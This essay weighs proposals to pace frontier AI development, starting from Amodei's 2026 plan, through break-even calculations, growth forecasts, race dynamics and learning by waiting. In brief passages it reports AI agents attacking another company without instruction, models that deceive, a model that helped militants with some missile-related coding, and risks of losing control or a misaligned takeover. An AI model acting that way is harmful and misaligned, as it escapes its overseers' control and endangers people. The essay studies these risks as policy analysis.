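In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Researchers would have to use the time to work on alignment, making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

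The break-even formula assumes that a slowdown delays all the benefits of general AI, and that the same technology produces both the growth and the danger. Either assumption could be wrong for an actual slowdown.

### From two years to a few days

Amodei calls his plan pacing and distinguishes it from a halt. Companies would keep training models but spend more time making each one safe, and outside evaluators working inside the companies would check that they did. Later steps would require coordination between companies in democratic countries, and then with governments such as China's. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said he agreed that companies need to pace the development of frontier AI, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

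A group of 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had already made a more limited request in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law instead. The law would include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also postponed the initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January (La Nación, *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*).

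These measures would delay general AI by much less than a year. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model. For the waiting periods, the table shows how long they would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work if companies applied them to every new model. For the training delay, it shows the effect on dangerous capabilities in general. The break-evens are original calculations for 10 percent growth.

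| Measure | Estimated delay | Break-even, gamma 1 | Break-even, gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training one model six weeks later | 2 to 3 days | 0.005 points | 0.001 points |
| 14-day waiting period | 4 weeks | 0.056 points | 0.015 points |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 3.5 to 5 months | 0.21 to 0.30 points | 0.057 to 0.081 points |
| Amodei's lower figure | One year | 0.72 points | 0.19 points |
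| Amodei's higher figure | Two years | 1.4 points | 0.38 points |

Postponing one training run causes little delay because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay, and he stresses that all the estimates are very uncertain.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost laughable. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85, when he wants the car to stop. This is a strong objection to the claim that the waiting period is sufficient, but it doesn't show that the waiting period is a bad idea. A four-week delay sacrifices little, so it is worthwhile even if it removes only a little risk.

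### Which benefits would arrive later

A delay of general AI would leave in place the kinds of tools on which Acemoglu bases his 0.66 percent forecast. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* makes the stronger claim that today's AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if companies stopped developing better models, as long as they built more data centres. If that is right, someone who accepts Acemoglu's forecast should put the cost of the delay near zero.

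The effect of a slowdown depends on its design, because existing tools and new research use the same chips. In Gan's scenario, a company at full speed uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 50 percent to make its models more capable and 5 percent for safety research. A pause that gave all of it to customers would more than double their share and might bring Acemoglu's gains forward. Another policy in the same paper gives customers none for two and a half years, which would take away tools that people already use.

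In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want any pacing to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, or even to speed it up. They would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to wider use of the AI they have. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the disadvantages, partly because governments might regulate badly.

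Explosive growth is different because it depends on general AI, so a delay would postpone all of it. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, argued in June 2026 that pauses give up compounding growth, and he cited an essay that puts a large dollar value on small amounts of progress. Clancy, in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, supposes that US income per person grows by 2.1 percent for one year and then returns to its usual 2 percent:

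1. Output per person is about $90,000, so the extra 0.1 percent is worth $90 a year. Later growth builds on the higher level, so people keep this gain.
2. The average American has about 25 working years left. Over that time the gain adds up to $2,250 a person, or $765 billion for 340 million people.
3. If medicine also advances 5 percent faster for one year, life expectancy rises by an extra 1.8 days. At $282,000 for a year of life, this is worth $1,410 a person, or $479 billion.

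The total is about $1.2 trillion. If cutting a person's risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000, doing so for a country of 340 million people is worth $34 trillion. A delay that cost $1.2 trillion would therefore break even if it cut everyone's risk by about 0.037 percentage points. Clancy's essay is not about AI pauses and doesn't make this comparison.

Krier is right that the loss from a delay can be permanent. If general AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent, postponing it by a year leaves consumption 7.7 percent lower in every later year, a gap that widens in dollars as everyone gets richer. The break-even formula already includes this loss in every future year, so compounding is not an additional loss. Krier's argument is also weaker for a one-off gain such as the one Acemoglu forecasts, because the delayed economy catches up once the gain has fully arrived.

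### Which risk belongs with which forecast

The break-even for Acemoglu's one-off gain is a risk reduction of about 0.0017 percentage points. That gain and a 10 percent risk from superintelligence usually describe different technologies, so combining them makes the case for delay look stronger than it is. Removing even a five-thousandth of the risk would seem to justify a one-year delay. Jones expects the AI that would transform living standards to be the most dangerous too. If AI only becomes a better writing and programming assistant, there is no 10 percent risk of extinction for a delay to reduce.

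The reason a forecaster expects modest growth matters. Acemoglu expects it partly because he doubts that general AI is near. The economists in Karger's survey expect modest growth even if AI surpasses people at most work, mainly because firms would adopt it slowly. Since slow adoption does not make a powerful system easier to control, these economists can consistently combine one extra point of growth with the full risk of general AI. The break-even for a one-year slowdown is then 0.13 points at gamma 1 and 0.059 at gamma 2.

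Misuse is another exception, because AI could help with cyberattacks or bioterrorism, both on Amodei's list of risks, without doing much for GDP. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* describes a Washington Post report that militants in Yemen used Claude's coding tools while working on guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude blocked many of their requests but answered some. The group did not succeed, and rockets do not threaten humanity's survival, so the case shows only that limited tools can already help people who want to do serious harm.

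A delay also leaves existing models available. It can temporarily keep more dangerous models from people who would misuse them, and it gives companies and governments time to improve their defences. Someone who fears misuse of existing models should therefore care more about what companies and governments do during a slowdown than about how long it lasts.

Harm short of extinction also matters when the expected benefit of AI is small. Amodei cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, without being told to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. On Acemoglu's forecast, a year's delay costs Americans at most about $80 billion. If such an attack would cost them $300 billion, a delay that lowered its probability by 27 percentage points would pay for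 itself. With 10 percent growth, however, the delay costs about $9 trillion even at gamma 2, so preventing an attack of this size would offset little of the cost.

### Averaging over the forecasts

People who are unsure about growth can average over the forecasts. Suppose someone puts a 90 percent probability on Acemoglu's one-off gain and 10 percent on lasting growth of 30 percent. (Karger's economists gave rapid AI progress 14 percent, but they expected far less growth from it.) At gamma 1, the calculation for a one-year delay is:

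1. The delay loses 13.9 years of today's consumption if growth is explosive and 0.0059 years if it isn't, for an expected loss of 1.39 years.
2. Expected welfare with AI is 0.9 × 350.3 + 0.1 × 1,050, or 420.3 years.
3. Dividing 1.39 by 420.3 gives a break-even of 0.33 points.

At gamma 2, the break-even is 0.028 points. The explosive case accounts for over 99 percent of the loss at gamma 1 and about 95 percent at gamma 2, so for someone who takes explosive growth at all seriously, it hardly matters whether the delay also postpones Acemoglu's gains.

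The calculation has to average welfare rather than growth rates. The average growth rate in this example is 4.8 percent, and using it at gamma 2 would give a break-even of 0.12 points, more than four times too high. Steady growth of 4.8 percent is worth much more than a one-in-ten chance of 30 percent growth, because most of the extra income in the explosive case goes to people whose utility is already near its ceiling.

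The figures of 0.33 and 0.028 points apply if the danger is the same whether or not growth explodes. If catastrophe is possible only in the explosive world, the delay has to reduce the risk within that world by 1.3 points at gamma 1 or 0.26 at gamma 2. That world has a one in ten chance of occurring, so the overall risk has to fall by only 0.13 or 0.026 points.

| Chance of 30 percent growth | Same risk in both worlds, gamma 1 | Same risk in both worlds, gamma 2 | Risk only if growth explodes, gamma 1 | Risk only if growth explodes, gamma 2 |
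|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.040 points | 0.0042 points | 1.4 points | 0.40 points |
| 10 percent | 0.33 points | 0.028 points | 1.3 points | 0.26 points |
| 50 percent | 0.99 points | 0.13 points | 1.3 points | 0.25 points |

The last two columns give the cut needed within the explosive world, and they barely change with its probability. In an ordinary future, the delay costs almost nothing and achieves nothing, so the decision depends almost entirely on the explosive future. Two people who completely disagree about the chance of explosive growth should therefore agree about the delay, provided they both think that only AI capable of causing such growth is dangerous and expect safety research to reduce that danger equally fast. They would disagree only if one of them considers explosive growth so unlikely that even the small gains Acemoglu forecasts matter.

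### The value of a later catastrophe

A delay can be worthwhile even if safety research achieves nothing. If launching general AI would kill everyone, waiting a year gives them one more year to live. The simple break-even formula leaves out this benefit. That is reasonable for a risk of 1 percent, but not for the much higher risks that some advocates of a slowdown expect.

In Jones's model, a year of ordinary life is worth 5.95 years of consumption after discounting. At gamma 2 and 10 percent growth, a one-year delay loses 0.65 years if the launch succeeds. With a risk of P at launch, people gain the 5.95 with probability P and lose the 0.65 with probability 1 − P. The delay therefore pays without any reduction in risk if

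P × 5.95 > (1 − P) × 0.65

which holds when P is above about 10 percent. At gamma 1, the delay loses 3.96 years instead of 0.65, and the threshold is 40 percent. If AI brings 30 percent growth, the thresholds rise to 13 percent at gamma 2 and 70 percent at gamma 1.

At gamma 2, the adopt-or-never cutoff is 4.9 percent, so people facing a 10 percent risk should already refuse to launch. The same is true at gamma 1, where the cutoff is 36 percent. Someone who supports a one-year delay only because it postpones a catastrophe should therefore want to keep waiting until the risk falls, and never launch if it doesn't.

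Below these thresholds, the safe year still makes a delay easier to justify. With a risk of 5 percent and growth of 10 percent, the risk reduction needed to justify a one-year delay falls from 0.72 to 0.64 percentage points at gamma 1, and from 0.19 to 0.10 at gamma 2. This benefit is smaller if the systems already in use could cause a catastrophe during the delay.

### How much risk could a year remove?

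Amodei does not quantify the reduction in risk he expects, but Gan's scenario includes figures. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months, with a 75 percent risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI. One of the slower policies lowers that risk to 8 percent.

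Under that policy, the company spends a year putting all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after the year the company has four times as much. It can then keep up the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and the rest still goes to safety research. Customers get nothing until development is complete, 30 months after the start. They lose all the value of AI services for the first two years, but only 13 percent over five years, because the services become far more valuable towards the end.

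Even this assumes that safety research is only 69 percent as productive as in Gan's main case. At the main case's productivity, the policy of this type that loses the least value while keeping the monthly risk under the same limit requires seven and a half months of safety research before development resumes. It gives up 4.1 percent of the five-year value.

A reduction of 67 points is more than thirty times the largest reduction needed to justify a one-year delay at the standard discount rate. But the figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from measurements. The group judged that a system in which outside assessors limit each company's risk would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later risk, or about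 64 percent in a year. If the group was too optimistic about outside assessors, or if their effect would not resemble that of a pause, the estimate of an 8 percent remaining probability of catastrophe is too low.

The starting risk is also disputed. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If Gan's policy removed the same share of a 5 percent risk, it would reduce the risk by about 4.7 points, to 0.3 percent. That reduction is still well above any break-even for a one-year delay at 2 percent discounting. From a starting risk of 1 percent, the reduction would be about 0.94 points, which is enough to justify the delay at 10 percent growth but not at 30 percent growth with gamma at 1.

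Houlden's extension of Jones's model assumes much slower progress. It lets a planner choose how long to pause while safety research lowers the yearly danger of running AI. In one case the danger falls by about 10 percent each year of the pause, from 1 percent to 0.6 percent after five years and 0.27 percent after thirteen. Houlden originally found that a pause was worthwhile only if research was fairly fast and either gamma or the discount rate was low.

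In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in these results. The program had searched for the best pause only among similar lengths, so it could miss a better pause of a very different length. This can happen when a short pause does more harm than good but a longer one would be worthwhile. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses in additional cases. The correction does not apply to Houlden's separate results for a six-month pause, most of which were unfavourable.

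For each rate of progress, the next table shows the lowest starting risk at which a one-year delay is worthwhile in the break-even model. The calculation includes the benefit of a safe year.

| Risk that safety research removes in a year | 10 percent growth, gamma 1 | 10 percent growth, gamma 2 | 30 percent growth, gamma 1 | 30 percent growth, gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 percent | 9.9 percent | 70 percent | 13 percent |
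| 10 percent of it (Houlden) | 6.5 percent | 1.7 percent | 12 percent | 2.2 percent |
| 64 percent of it (Gan) | 1.1 percent | 0.29 percent | 2.0 percent | 0.38 percent |

If the starting risk is 5 percent, Gan's rate justifies the delay in every column, while Houlden's rate justifies it only when gamma is 2. The productivity of safety research therefore matters more here than whether AI brings growth of 10 or 30 percent.

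Amodei thinks this productivity has risen sharply. He writes that models in 2023 were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Current models show such behaviour, so researchers can now study it. This is a good reason to expect more from a slowdown now than three years ago, but we can't infer from it whether a year would remove a tenth of the risk or two thirds.

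Lifland is much less optimistic. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and doubts that researchers are a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. A one-year delay could still pass the test, because it has to remove only a small part of the risk. It would fail if safety research did not reduce the risk until a breakthrough that was certain to take longer than a year.

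### When a slowdown raises the risk

A slowdown in one country could let another take the lead. Suppose a year's pause lowers the leader's risk from 10 to 8 percent, but creates a one-in-five chance that a less careful rival, whose risk is 20 percent, overtakes it. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 20, or 10.4 percent, which is higher than without the pause. Amodei accepts that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on chip exports and better protection against the theft of models.

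Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a rival that starts six months behind. If the leader stops, the rival needs 12 months to catch up instead of six, because 81 percent of its progress at first comes from what it learns from the leader, and this source disappears as the gap closes. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, similarly argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to imitate and less valuable secrets to steal. The two works are not independent evidence, because Gan sets the six and 12 months to match the AI Futures Project's judgments, and the 81 percent follows from them.

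A pacing rule can backfire even if a rival never overtakes the leader. In Gan's model, two rules reduce the leader's risk but raise the risk for the world. One limits the monthly risk, and the other makes the leader do its research with older models. Both slow the leader mainly near the end, which lets the rival catch up when the systems are most dangerous. Rules that reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research avoid this problem because they spread the delay more evenly.

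Amodei's waiting period resembles the rule about older models. But it lasts two or three months, whereas the research models in Gan's single-country scenario are 21 months old, so the result may not apply to it. The result still suggests that lawmakers should ask when a rule would slow companies down, as well as by how much.

A joint pause would avoid giving the rival time to catch up, but it gets harder to maintain. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the sooner a country that secretly resumed development could reach the frontier. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. The shorter warning time requires more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries.

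In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months, so a one-year pause is feasible but a two-year pause would require better terms. If both countries verifiably carried out safety research during the pause, the agreement could last about 25 months. Halving the cost of monitoring in the basic example would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost would make any agreement impossible. These limits also depend on the rival's strength. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

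### Waiting in order to learn

Besides making AI safer, a delay might reveal how dangerous it is. Suppose AI has a 5 percent chance of being fatally flawed and would otherwise bring 10 percent growth. If researchers discover the flaw during a year's wait, nobody launches the system. Assuming they never reject a safe system by mistake, the wait is worthwhile if they would find a real flaw at least 20 percent of the time when gamma is 1, or at least 2 percent of the time when gamma is 2.

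Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) study this kind of learning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, society finds out over time whether a new technology causes serious harm, and the best course is to adopt it gradually. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, society should adopt a technology more slowly when it promises faster growth. The break-even tables suggest the opposite, that faster growth always makes a delay harder to justify, because they hold the risk fixed as growth rises.

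In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) call this learning by waiting. They contrast it with learning by doing, where people discover a technology's effects by developing it further or using it more widely. Learning by waiting postpones the benefits, while learning by doing risks scaling up a dangerous technology that nobody can withdraw. Amodei's remark about the models of 2023 implies that AI companies have needed both kinds of learning. They had to build more capable systems before they could study deception, but they now want time to study it before building the next ones.

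Koh and Sanguanmoo find that when both kinds of learning matter, the best protection against the worst case is for regulators to limit how fast a company can scale up the technology and to revise that limit as evidence comes in. This works even if the company knows more than the regulator or cares less about harm to others. A fixed delay of one or two years can't be adjusted in response to evidence. If tests went well after six months, the rest of the delay would postpone the benefits for little gain in safety. Even two years might be too short if the tests went badly.
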